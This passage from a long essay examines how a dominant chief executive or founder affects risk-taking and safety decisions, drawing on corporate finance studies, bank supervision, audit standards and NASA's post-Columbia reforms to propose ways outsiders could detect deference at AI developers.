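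Founder-led companies also did better on average. Compared with similar companies, they had higher market values relative to their assets, and their return on assets was about 1.7 percentage points higher. But the sample may overstate their performance, because a company that risked everything in 1993 and went bankrupt wouldn't have been in the Fortune 500 in 1998. Adams and colleagues point out that losing such companies should hide some of the extra variance, which makes their main result more convincing. But the result on averages is less convincing, because the worst outcomes are missing. If half of founder-led companies doubled in value and half went bankrupt, while every other company grew by 20%, founder-led companies would do worse overall, but a sample of survivors would show them growing five times as fast.

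In the 1990s sample, returns were no more variable at companies whose chief executive helped to choose directors. This result is relevant to Anthropic's trust, which elects most of the company's directors. Perhaps outside directors are too far from daily decisions to moderate them, and the balance of power among the executives matters more. If so, a Responsible Scaling Officer willing to refuse a signature might do more to prevent extreme decisions than an independently chosen board. But the measure of the chief executive's influence was crude, because it counted only a formal role in nominations.

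### More evidence that power increases risk

Before the 2008 financial crisis, some lenders took risks that went far beyond volatile returns. Subprime lending, or lending to borrowers with poor credit, grew from $65 billion in 1997 to $665 billion in 2005. In *CEO Power and Risk Taking*, Lewellyn and Muller-Kahle (2012) compared 37 companies that specialized in these loans with 37 similar companies that didn't. The specialists tended to have more powerful chief executives.

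Lewellyn and Muller-Kahle explain this with a psychological theory that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and less to threats. Lack of information is a less likely explanation, since the general counsel of one major subprime lender said everyone in the industry had known about the risk. A chief executive could likewise receive every warning from her safety team and still go ahead because the possible gains seem more vivid to her than the dangers. However, the researchers chose an industry they already knew had collapsed, and in a different decade the same boldness might have looked like good judgment.

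The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *CEO power and firm risk*, Aldawsari, Choudhry and Luo (2024) used 12,836 annual observations of listed companies in the G7 countries from 2006 to 2021. Companies with more powerful chief executives had more volatile share prices, mostly because of company-specific events rather than market-wide movements. The effect changed little during the financial crisis but disappeared during the pandemic. Aldawsari and colleagues suggest that powerful leaders become more careful in a crisis unlike any they have experienced.

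That would be encouraging for AI, whose worst dangers are also unfamiliar but can be easier to overlook than the pandemic was in 2020. A chief executive reading an ambiguous test result can easily conclude that nothing unusual is happening.

Nonprofit organizations may give a powerful leader even more freedom. In *Do Powerful CEOs determine Microfinance Performance?*, Galema and colleagues (2012) studied 280 institutions that make small loans to poor people. They concluded that powerful chief executives had more freedom to make decisions at nonprofit lenders than at others, and made more extreme and generally worse decisions there. The comparison with OpenAI is loose, because its nonprofit parent gets far more outside attention than a small charitable lender, but it suggests that removing the profit motive from the top of an organization won't necessarily restrain the person who runs it.

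### When powerful leaders play it safe

Pathan (2009), by contrast, found that powerful chief executives at American bank holding companies used their influence over the board to reduce risk. They had good reason to be careful because a chief executive, unlike most shareholders, usually has his career and much of his wealth tied to one company. But a later analysis of 908 listed American banks between 1990 and 2015 linked powerful chief executives to excessive risk.

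*CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns* (Gong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) challenges Adams and colleagues most directly. It measures how buyers' share prices reacted to the announcements of 3,180 acquisitions by American companies between 1996 and 2023. When the chief executive's power was one standard deviation higher, good reactions were about 5.7% smaller and bad ones about 5.1% smaller. Powerful chief executives seemed to avoid the riskiest deals, including some that would have paid off.

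Gong and colleagues think powerful chief executives turn down risky acquisitions to protect themselves. Acquisitions are highly visible, and a failed one can damage a chief executive's reputation or get him fired, while he rarely gets into trouble for turning down a risky deal. A powerful chief executive can turn one down even if the board would have liked to try it. The effect was stronger when markets were volatile and weaker after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the oversight of American companies and presumably left chief executives less room to follow their own preferences.

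Fear of personal blame could also make an AI company's leader cautious, but only if people would connect a failure with the leader's decision. Investors judge an acquisition within days, while it might take years to trace an attack back to a model, and the company could argue that the attacker would have succeeded without the model. A founder with voting control also has less reason to worry about dismissal.

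### Why the results conflict

A review of 131 papers on chief executive power, covering 1995 to 2023, found mixed results on nearly every subject. Most of the papers on risk linked greater power to more risk-taking, but several linked it to less.

Researchers measure chief executive power in different ways. Most begin with Finkelstein's four sources of power and then choose different indicators for them, such as titles, years in the job, shareholdings, or the chief executive's share of what the top five executives earn. Some of these indicators conflict. Adams and colleagues counted a chief executive as more powerful if no other executive sat on the board, while Gong and colleagues did so if the board had few independent directors. A board on which the chief executive is the only insider usually has many independent directors, so the same person could look powerful in one study and weak in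 the other.

The two studies also disagree about what power lets a chief executive do. Both rely on Sah and Stiglitz, but Adams and colleagues treat a powerful leader as someone who can approve a plan without persuading others, while Gong and colleagues treat a powerful leader as an extra gatekeeper who can reject a plan that others like. In the example with three reviewers, suppose the chief executive has the same 20% error rate. If she can only block a release, she is a fourth independent reviewer, and the chance of approving a dangerous model falls to 0.16%. If she can approve it whatever the others think, the chance is 20%.

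Safety frameworks differ on whether the chief executive can decide alone. OpenAI's chief executive can approve a launch without anyone else's consent, while at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each block a Risk Report. If the officer always defers to the chief executive, the two arrangements work the same way in practice.

The relationship may also change direction as power grows. In *How do powerful CEOs view corporate risk-taking?*, Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and Tong (2015) measured power by the chief executive's share of top executives' pay, using more than 12,000 observations from 1992 to 2012. Chief executives with relatively little power were cautious, but those above a certain level compromised less with other executives and chose riskier strategies. Researchers could therefore find that power reduces risk if their sample contained mostly weak chief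 executives, and that it increases risk if most were dominant.

Zou and colleagues (2021) found that formal power was associated with higher risk and informal power with lower risk. This is a reason not to assume that influence without a title is more dangerous than formal authority, although their measures of informal power don't show whether anyone deferred.

The finance researcher Shahbaz Sheikh used data on American non-financial companies from 1992 to 2015 and found that a chief executive's power increased risk only where competition was intense or corporate governance was strong. Governance that is good for shareholders pushes managers to take the risks that shareholders want, which may be larger than the managers would choose for themselves, and it isn't designed to protect anyone else. This could explain why powerful executives took more risk under strong governance, rather than less.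 The result on competition is more worrying for AI, since the leading developers are racing each other.

Finally, a company can take more of one kind of risk and less of another. *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs* (Nishikawa, 2020) examined American companies from 2001 to 2014. Those led by founders had higher overall risk and took more operational risk but less financial risk. In a related analysis, they were also less likely to face lawsuits. A founder might therefore borrow cautiously and avoid legal trouble but still risk the company's survival on an untested product, which investors would miss if they looked only at the balance sheet.

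Most of this evidence is correlational, and no method for separating cause from effect has settled whether a chief executive's power affects corporate risk-taking. A board may give a bold chief executive power because it wants boldness. In that case, taking the power away wouldn't necessarily make the company more cautious, and might only make the executive leave.

### Recalls and injuries

Volatile share prices and bad acquisitions mostly hurt investors. Fewer researchers have studied harm to customers and workers, which is closer to the concern about AI.

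Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. They compared the share of each executive's pay that came as stock options with product recalls in the following year, and found that companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in options went on to have more recalls (Gilroy, 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*). An option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. If that price is $100 and the shares rise to $150, the holder gains $50 a share, but if they fall to $50, the holder loses nothing. The University of Exeter's *Awarding stocks to CEOs can increase workplace misconduct* describes similar research, in which pay that encouraged risk-taking was associated with more health and safety violations.

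According to Gilroy, founders were "more or less immune" to the effect of stock options, perhaps because they care about protecting what they built. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, adds that recalls were less common at companies whose chief executives were founders or had long tenures. Only the second finding suggests that founders' products might be safer, since the first is about how founders respond to one form of pay.

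Even that suggestion is uncertain, because a recall requires both a defect and a decision to act on it. A company that recalls nine of its ten defective products looks worse than one that recalls eight of twenty. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* examined 2,144 recalls of medical devices by 50 companies from 2002 to 2015. The larger the chief executive's stake, the longer the company took to recall a faulty device, and the delay was greatest for the most dangerous faults. Share prices fell further after slow recalls, so chief executives with a lot of stock tended to delay even though they had a financial reason to act quickly.

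Two other results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Jia (2024), in *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry*, studied 19 carmakers from 1994 to 2019 and found fewer recalls when the chief executive also chaired the board. These carmakers may have built better cars, or their leaders may have been better able to resist a recall. Among 125 consumer-product companies, recalls were 77% more common in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later. New leaders are unlikely to make products suddenly worse and then better, but they may find it easier to admit to a defect they can blame on somebody else.

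AI incident reports will have the same ambiguity. If a developer with a dominant founder reports few safety problems, its models may be safer, or its staff may be slower to call something a problem.

Workplace injuries are somewhat easier to count, although employers still supply the figures. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (2021) used 31,924 annual records from individual American workplaces between 2002 and 2011. Companies had fewer injuries and illnesses when their chief executives drew power from their position or expertise, and more when the power came from ownership.

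This fits the slow recalls by chief executives with large stakes, and the two findings together give some reason to worry more about ownership than about titles. An owner-manager keeps more of the money the company saves by skimping on safety, and is harder to remove if people get hurt. Among AI company leaders, the comparison applies most clearly to Musk and Zuckerberg, who have voting control, and least to Altman.

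Power can also help a leader who cares about safety. Michel Magnan and two colleagues studied more than 500 chief executives of large American companies and identified the tenth who had lived, between the ages of five and 15, in the counties with the most economic damage from natural disasters (Claims Journal, 2026). These executives' companies had about 24% fewer workplace injuries than comparable companies. The difference was larger when the chief executive was powerful relative to the board, when investors were pressing for higher earnings and when unions were weak.

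In Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*, Magnan argues that a weak chief executive gives in when the board complains about the cost of safety, while a powerful one who believes in it can go ahead anyway. On this account, power makes a company's conduct depend more on what its leader values, which would explain why powerful chief executives look reckless in some samples and protective in others.

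Childhood disasters are an indirect measure of values, however, and research on other traits is contradictory. RAND's *The Role of Leadership and Governance in Occupational Safety and Health* reports more injuries at companies with overconfident leaders, while Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, found fewer. A board would therefore have little evidence for selecting a safe chief executive by personality.

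### When the worst outcome is permanent

These researchers measured leaders' titles, shares and pay rather than deference, and then looked at results. Their findings therefore cover both leaders who openly gave orders and those whose staff guessed what they wanted. They studied mostly large, established companies, and none of the outcomes was a catastrophe.

Financial variance is a particularly poor proxy for catastrophic risk, because a company's shares can be volatile when it keeps surprising investors with good products and steady while it builds something that endangers only outsiders.

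But if power widened the spread of safety outcomes, as it seems to widen the spread of returns, the consequences could be serious. Suppose the outcomes of a company's major decisions follow a bell curve, and a catastrophe is any outcome more than three standard deviations below the average. Now suppose the curve widens while the average and the threshold for catastrophe stay where they were.

| Spread of outcomes | Chance of catastrophe per decision |
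|---|---|
| Original | 0.13%, or about 1 in 740 |
| 18.5% wider | 0.57%, or about 1 in 180 |
| Twice as wide | 6.7%, or about 1 in 15 |

Increasing the spread by less than a fifth makes a catastrophe about four times as likely. Better decisions could offset this, but only if the average improved by more than half the original standard deviation. Real dangers from AI may not follow a bell curve, so the exact figures mean little. But a modest change in the spread can still make rare events much more or less likely, and a company's ordinary results would hardly reveal the change.

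Shareholders can reasonably accept a wider spread of outcomes. Adams and colleagues warn that restraining chief executives would mean fewer very large successes, which venture funds and other diversified investors rely on. The public can't spread its risk like this, because no number of excellent products would make up for one engineered epidemic. This is an argument for limiting a leader's power over the few decisions that could cause permanent harm, while leaving her free to take risks on prices, products and research.

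Researchers can't test these ideas statistically on AI developers because there are only a handful of leading companies. Founders run OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which leaves almost no companies run by non-founders for comparison. Musk, Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg could also each differ in either direction from the average effect of a powerful chief executive, even if researchers agreed on that average. To judge any one of them, an outsider would need evidence about how that company actually makes its decisions.

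## How an outsider can tell who really decided

A safety committee's minutes usually record who attended, which documents they had and how they voted. In the launch story, the minutes would show the same hour's discussion of the weapons test and the same vote to approve whether the members agreed with the chief executive or deferred to her. More detailed minutes wouldn't help much, because people who defer can usually give respectable reasons for their votes. The person who writes the minutes may also be deferring, or may be the leader. At Pulaski Savings Bank, a small Chicago bank that failed in January 2025, the chief executive prepared the board's minutes.

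Bank examiners, auditors and the Dutch central bank have had to find out who really runs an institution whose paperwork is in order. Most of what they look for also exists at AI companies, though none of their methods was designed for such companies.

### How bank examiners look for a dominant official

The FDIC, which insures deposits at American banks and supervises many of them, tells its examiners to watch for a dominant official. This is a person, family or group of shareholders with material influence over virtually all of a bank's decisions about policies and operations, with or without a title or salary. Someone who merely holds several jobs at a small bank doesn't count.

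Bank examiners first ask whether the official runs the bank without challenge from the board, sets its strategy, or controls what the directors are told. Then they look for limits on his influence. They ask whether the committees that oversee major risks visibly affect decisions, whether the internal auditor is independent, and whether any recent change of outside auditor was an attempt to get a more favorable opinion. They describe the official's influence and the strength of the controls in their report. If they are worried, they raise the matter with the board and can lower the bank's rating, even when its finances look satisfactory.

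A dominant official isn't automatically a bad sign under this guidance, since he may be the only person at a small bank who knows how to run it. Examiners worry when the bank also has weak controls, a passive board or a risky strategy. The same approach seems right for AI developers. Several of their founders would probably meet much of the definition of a dominant official, so an outsider would learn more from looking at what limits them.

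The FDIC's Office of Inspector General, which audits the agency, has often found a dominant official at banks in trouble. For its report *Division of Supervision and Consumer Protection's Assessment of Bank Management* (2004), auditors looked at six banks that were still open but had the worst possible rating, and found a dominant official at all six. The inspector general also attributed each of the last three bank failures it had reviewed largely to a dominant official.

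These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the auditors didn't examine any healthy banks for comparison. About half the banks the FDIC supervised had $100 million or less in assets, and most banks of that size may well have a dominant official. If 90% of them did, six picked at random would all have one 53% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time if only half did.

Later reviews covered many more failures but didn't settle the question. FDIC OIG's *Follow-up Audit of FDIC Supervision Program Enhancements* (2010) drew on reviews of 72 failed banks and criticized examiners for often reporting a dominant official's harmful influence only once the bank was deteriorating, but it didn't count how many of the 72 had such an official. The Treasury OIG (2016) analyzed 119 failures among banks that other regulators supervised. It found that 75% had concentrated their lending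 in commercial real estate, and it didn't list dominant officials among the most common causes. There is reasonable evidence that a dominant official is a warning sign at a bank with weak controls, but not that he makes failure more likely by himself.

A dominant person tends to emerge early, when people are least inclined to act on the sign. The FDIC OIG (2004) traced ten bank failures through four stages. A dominant person emerged in the first stage, as the bank adopted an aggressive strategy, and in the second the bank grew fast and looked strong. Examiners can take years to designate someone a dominant official. Illinois regulators closed Metropolitan Capital, a Chicago bank, in January 2026 (FDIC OIG, *Failed Bank Review*, 2026). According to the law firm Orrick (2026), examiners had designated its chairman and chief executive a dominant official in April 2025, and the inspector general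 thought they could have done so in 2022.

Examiners never applied the label at Pulaski. The chief executive there was also the chief financial officer and the chief credit officer, and prepared the board's minutes and various reports for it. In FDIC OIG's *In-Depth Review of Pulaski Savings Bank* (2026), examiners explained that they hadn't thought this amounted to material influence. At least $20.7 million in customer deposits turned out to be missing from the bank's main records, and its failure cost the insurance fund an amount equal to about 62% of the bank's assets. FDIC staff later agreed that the label would have been appropriate, but said it wouldn't have changed what they did, because they had already been pressing the bank for years about its weak board and its plans for succession.

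The chief executive's unexpected absence during Pulaski's 2023 examination also tested who ran the bank. The bank couldn't produce its capital plan, its analysis of credit losses or its board minutes. An outsider could ask an AI developer what its safety committee decided the last time the chief executive was on vacation, and whether anyone waited for her to come back.

### How auditors look for override

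Financial auditors must treat management override as a risk at every company, even without evidence that a particular executive is overbearing, because executives can get around controls that otherwise work well. Both the American standard on fraud, AS 2401, and its international counterpart, ISA 240, require this.

Auditors test entries in the company's books, especially unusual ones and those made at the end of a reporting period. They also ask why the company entered into any large transaction outside its normal business. They review management's estimates for bias, partly by comparing the previous year's estimates with what happened later. A company might have estimated how many customers wouldn't pay, how long its machines would last and how much it would lose in a lawsuit. Even if each figure was defensible, the auditor has to consider whether management was biased if they all leaned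 toward higher profits.

The review of estimates is the most useful of these for AI safety, because a committee that makes "a holistic judgment," in OpenAI's phrase, is making an estimate. A reviewer could collect every ambiguous test result from the past two years and see how the company settled it. If ambiguous results were equally likely to go either way, ten in a row would favor launching about once in a thousand times. But most ambiguous results could be false alarms, and a committee that treated them that way would be right. So the reviewer would also need to check what later testing showed. If three of the ten models turned out to be more dangerous than the company had estimated and none turned out to be safer, the errors would all have favored launching, which would at least be suspicious.

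This procedure can detect deference as well as override because it doesn't require evidence of an order or a disagreement. But it can't distinguish a committee that leaned toward launching to please the chief executive from one that was sincerely optimistic.

### How the Dutch central bank watches boards

After the 2008 financial crisis, De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, began to supervise behavior and culture at financial institutions and hired psychologists to help. It described its approach in a 2015 book, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*. Supervisors look at what people visibly do, the group dynamics behind it, and the beliefs group members share.

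Supervisors usually start an assessment with documents, such as minutes, strategy papers and organization charts. They may survey staff or ask the board to assess itself. They interview directors, executives and more junior staff, and they may sit in on a board meeting to note who speaks first, who asks questions, and what happens to someone who disagrees. They then compare these sources, discuss their conclusions with the board, and later check whether anything has changed.

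Suppose the directors of an AI company all describe their discussions as lively, but the minutes of the past year contain hardly any questions about safety. At the meeting the supervisors attend, the chief executive gives her opinion before anyone else speaks, and the discussion then turns to how to act on it. Any one of these observations could mislead, but together they suggest that the directors' description is wrong.

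Observing a board meeting changes how people behave in it. A chief executive who has been warned can keep quiet for one afternoon, but may find it harder to make colleagues argue convincingly if they aren't used to it. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the method works, because supervisors' findings about particular institutions are normally confidential. The Dutch central bank also has legal power over the firms it supervises, whereas an AI developer in the United States can decline to let a psychologist into its board meetings.

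### Five checks for an AI developer

These methods suggest some checks that a reviewer with good access could carry out. None of them proves deference, and each has an innocent explanation that the reviewer would have to rule out.

| What to check | Possible sign of deference | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company set the launch date before the review | The committee delays models without a date but never those with one | The company announces dates only for models it expects to pass |
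| How often a recommendation changed a release | Years of approvals without a delay, an extra test or a new safeguard | Staff fixed the problems beforehand |
| Whether reports grew milder from draft to draft | Doubts disappear although nobody has run another test | An editor corrected an exaggeration |
| Who sets the committee's agenda, pay and membership | The chief executive or her staff control all three | The members have enough standing not to care |
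| What junior staff say in confidence | They describe a much greater risk than the committee's file does | They haven't seen everything the committee has |

The drafts are probably the best written evidence, because they preserve opinions from before people had finished adjusting them. A reviewer could mark every change in how the reports describe a risk, except those that followed new evidence. Suppose 12 changes remain and 11 of them make the wording milder. If each change were equally likely to make the wording milder or harsher, at least 11 of the 12 would make it milder only about 0.3% of the time. In one version of the launch story, the tester's warning grew milder on its way to the chief executive although the evidence hadn't changed. But testers might exaggerate in the first draft if they expect managers to tone it down, so the reviewer should also ask them whether the final version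 was fair.

A reviewer could interview the testers and the chief executive separately and ask what would have happened if somebody had requested three more weeks. If the testers are sure she would have refused and she is sure she would have agreed, the company has a problem whichever side is right, because the testers' belief was enough to stop them from asking.

Confidential interviews work better when many people were involved. If only three people ran the weapons test, their managers could guess who had complained about it. After the disputed dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026, some employees may not want to risk being identified. A reviewer can reduce that risk by interviewing everyone in the department, including people with nothing to report, and by leaving out of the report any details that only one person could know.

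### Thirty releases without an objection

A reviewer with no access to drafts or staff might still learn something by counting objections. Suppose an independent committee would object to 10% of the releases it considers, and a deferential one to 1%. Suppose also that a company has made thirty releases and its committee has objected to none of them.

An independent committee would let all thirty through with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and a deferential one with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The clean record is therefore about 17 times as likely if the committee is deferential. A reviewer who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 95% confident that the committee defers.

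The inference is much weaker if staff fix problems before the meeting, and a launch team that expects a tough committee has good reason to. If the team fixes four out of five problems that would have drawn an objection, the independent committee will object to only 2% of releases and will have a 55% chance of approving thirty in a row. Suppose the team facing a deferential committee doesn't bother, so that committee's chance of approving thirty in a row stays at 74%. The reviewer who started at 50% should then put the chance that the committee is deferential at only 58%.

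The reviewer can recover most of the lost information by looking for fixes made before the meeting. In this example, an independent committee should have caused about two or three over thirty releases, each an extra safeguard or a postponed date. The chance of finding neither fixes nor objections under an independent committee is back to 4%. This works only if the company records what it changed and why.

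The calculation also treats the thirty releases as separate decisions. If they were really ten models in three sizes each, and the committee decided once per model, an independent committee would have a 35% chance of a clean record and a deferential one 90%. With five major launches, the figures would be 59% and 95%, which are too close to conclude much from. The 10% is also a guess, and at a company whose models really were safe, even a fully independent committee might have nothing to object to.

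A company that knows outsiders are counting objections can raise the count with trivial ones. For example, a committee might object to the wording of a user manual twice a year but never delay a launch. The reviewer should therefore count only objections that changed the model, its safeguards or its release date.

### What outside reviewers see now

METR has had some of the best access of any outside reviewer. For an assessment published in November 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data on how fast its models were improving. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report had understated the acceleration.

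METR's disagreement with the August report is valuable because an outsider checked Anthropic's conclusion against Anthropic's own evidence. But it doesn't show why Anthropic's figure was too low. Staff might have softened the estimate because they thought the leadership wanted a reassuring one, or they might have measured progress differently in good faith. METR was assessing the speed of AI research. To find out why the figure was too low, it would have needed drafts of the report and interviews about how it was written.

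The outside reviews that Anthropic's policy requires have similar limits, because they cover the argument in a Risk Report and whether the company followed its procedures. A Responsible Scaling Officer who signed only because he thought Dario Amodei wanted him to would still have followed those procedures.

A reviewer can't compare the real decision-maker with the official one unless the company has named an official one, and at most developers a reviewer would struggle to establish who was supposed to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the documents generally left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 75%.

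Outside auditors are about to become more common. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported on December 3. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors about a month before anyone knows exactly what the standards require.

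Those standards will determine whether these auditors look at how decisions are made. If the standards cover only whether a company has a safety team, a committee and a record of approvals, a company whose committee always defers to the chief executive could pass. If they resemble the financial standards on override, auditors would have to assume that a chief executive can get around the controls and look for signs that she has.

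### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows these processes. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks.

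These duties would help an outsider learn who holds the formal authority, and they make it risky for a company to skip a step it has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation but says it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company's framework requires a committee to review each launch, however, the company has complied even when the committee simply defers to the chief executive. SB 53 doesn't provide for anyone to investigate why the members voted as they did.

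The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to making clear who is responsible for overseeing, managing and independently checking the most serious risks, and to giving those people enough resources. They also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of such a culture include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, giving the people who assess risk enough independence, and finding in anonymous surveys that employees are comfortable raising concerns. Developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that describes how they decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' views informed the decision.

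Of these arrangements, the code comes closest to examining how a decision was made, but the company writes the description and can run the survey itself. A developer could truthfully report that its committee met, considered the evaluators' comments and approved the model, and the AI Office would learn as little as it would from the minutes. To learn more, the office would need to ask for the drafts or talk to the testers. Some developers also have not signed the code. Meta declined in 2025, although the underlying law still applies to the company.

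### What even a good review can miss

A company's lawyers may prepare employees for interviews, often for legitimate reasons. Coached employees tend to describe the procedure instead of what happened, so a reviewer should ask about specific events, such as who first saw an ambiguous result and what that person did next. She can then check the answers against drafts and messages. If six people separately describe the company's culture in the same words, they are probably repeating what the lawyers told them.

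The published assessment leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, but readers have to take METR's word for much of its conclusion. Evidence about who influenced a decision would be even easier to withhold, since it would involve named employees, legal advice and private conversations.

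The company usually chooses its reviewer as well. A reviewer that hopes to be hired again may go easy on a founder without being told to, just as her own directors might. Anthropic's trust approves the choice of outside reviewers, which helps if the trustees are willing to refuse one. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes instead that the government authorize private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that opted in would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants these bodies to oversee whole companies instead of single models. Their oversight would include internal processes, which would suit an inquiry into who decides. He also wants several of these bodies to compete. If developers could pick among them, the most lenient would have an advantage. Ball's safeguards against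 this would depend on the government noticing that a certifier had become too friendly with its clients.

Even an honest reviewer with full access would miss some influence. In the launch story, the chief executive's only contribution was a remark at a staff meeting about how much depended on the launch date. A reviewer might hear about it if she asked the testers what they thought the chief executive wanted, and why. But a tester who learned at a previous job that launch dates were none of his business might not connect his silence with the chief executive. He could answer every question truthfully, and his drafts would be as mild as his final report because he had left out his doubts from the first draft.

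## Safeguards against a dominant leader, and the case for strong founders

A safeguard against deference helps only at the point where people would otherwise defer. If testers leave out their doubts, a committee that can stop a launch won't use that power well. Even a full report achieves little if the committee ignores it. Banks and NASA have been trying safeguards at several of these points for much longer than the AI companies have.

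### A risk officer with rank

An independent risk officer can take testers' warnings straight to the board, bypassing managers who want to launch. The best evidence comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 American bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank on the strength of its risk management, including whether one officer was responsible for risk across the company and how important that officer was. They then looked at each bank's "tail risk," the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year.

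Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, a smaller share of bad loans and better profits during the financial crisis of the next two years. The link with tail risk held from 1995 to 2010 even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, so it doesn't just reflect some banks always being better run. But a scare might lead a bank both to cut its risks and to promote its risk officer, in which case the officer wouldn't be the cause. Further tests suggested this couldn't explain the whole pattern, though the researchers think the two explanations are very hard to separate.

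Ellul and Yerramilli also considered whether banks appoint risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors, while executives and traders keep the real power. They found evidence against this for the average bank. But banks with more entrenched chief executives had weaker risk management, so the companies that most need a strong risk officer may be the least likely to have one. Bad experiences didn't reliably lead to stronger risk management, since banks hit hard by the Russian crisis of 1998 strengthened theirs no more than other banks did.

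A risk officer's pay may indicate how much power she has. Ellul and Yerramilli cite earlier research on mortgage lenders, which found fewer defaults where the risk manager received a larger share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives. An outsider could ask what that share is for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and who can dismiss the officer. High pay might make an officer more deferential if the chief executive can take it away.

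### Executives who were there first

People who don't owe their jobs to the chief executive have less reason to guess what she wants. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2013) counts a top executive as independent if he joined the company before the current chief executive took over. Companies with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. These results held after accounting for the board's independence.

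Landier and colleagues suggest that independent executives restrain the chief executive even though they formally work for her. But troubled companies may also bring in a new leader who replaces the old team, in which case the earlier trouble would explain both the poor results and the lack of independent executives.

OpenAI's history fits the first explanation. Ilya Sutskever joined in 2015 and Mira Murati in 2018, before Altman became chief executive in 2019. They supplied most of the case against him in 2023, and both have since left. This protection weakens as executives leave, because the chief executive usually chooses their replacements. If 15% of the remaining original executives leave each year, about a third are left after seven years.

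One measure counts executives as independent if they joined the company before the chief executive. Nobody can meet this test at a company still run by its founder, so Anthropic has no independent executives by this measure, although Dario Amodei's co-founders have shares and reputations of their own. The closest substitute would be a few senior people whom only the board can appoint or dismiss.

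### NASA's dissenters after Columbia

After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the investigators recommended an engineering authority that would control technical requirements and every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This was meant to stop the people who needed a launch from also judging whether the evidence was good enough. NASA adopted a version of this, with separate lines of authority for engineering and safety.

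The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the agency's head, decided to launch anyway. He argued that he was risking the shuttle rather than the crew, who could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that more delay would crowd later flights. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this reasoning and didn't appeal. Discovery flew safely in July.

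Griffin overrode his experts, but they hadn't deferred to him. They brought their objection to him as the person with the authority to decide, and he explained publicly why he disagreed, so the public could judge his reasons. OpenAI, by contrast, hasn't promised to publish its advisory group's recommendations.

A valve broke on a space shuttle flight, and in February 2009, after a very long review, NASA's managers sided with the doubters and declined to clear the next launch. The shuttle flew in March after engineers did more tests.

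The shuttle's 22 flights after Columbia, all completed without losing a crew, are only weak evidence that the new authority made it safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it had a 68% chance of completing another 22 without a loss. The two launch reviews are better evidence, because senior people objected to a launch their superiors wanted. An authority like this could still fail if its engineers expected their next jobs to be in the program they were reviewing.

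### Writing opinions down first

A committee can also ask its members to write down their views before the leader speaks. In an experiment Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard published in 1955, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own answers went along with the others much less often.

A safety committee could have each member write an estimate of the danger and a recommendation, and file them unedited before the meeting. Members then couldn't adjust their first opinions to what the chief executive says in the room, and a worried member would find out how many colleagues were also worried instead of guessing from their silence.

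It wouldn't have helped much in the launch story, where everyone knew what the chief executive wanted a week before the meeting. The people judging lines also had no careers at stake. The committee would do better to write down, before anyone announces a launch date, which test results would make it ask for a delay. Members who later changed that standard would have to explain why, which is harder than quietly reading an ambiguous result in the leader's favor.

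### A committee with its own analysts

A committee with its own staff and budget depends less on the people it supervises. In the earlier numerical example, if analysts raised the committee's chance of knowing the best plan from 20% to 60%, the launch team would make the choice in 36% of cases instead of 72%. The average decision would be worth 81.6 points to the committee instead of 63.2, not counting the analysts' pay.

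OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release and demand reports, but the people who write them work for Altman. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, can check more of the work himself because he helped develop one of the main methods for training language models while at OpenAI. He was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

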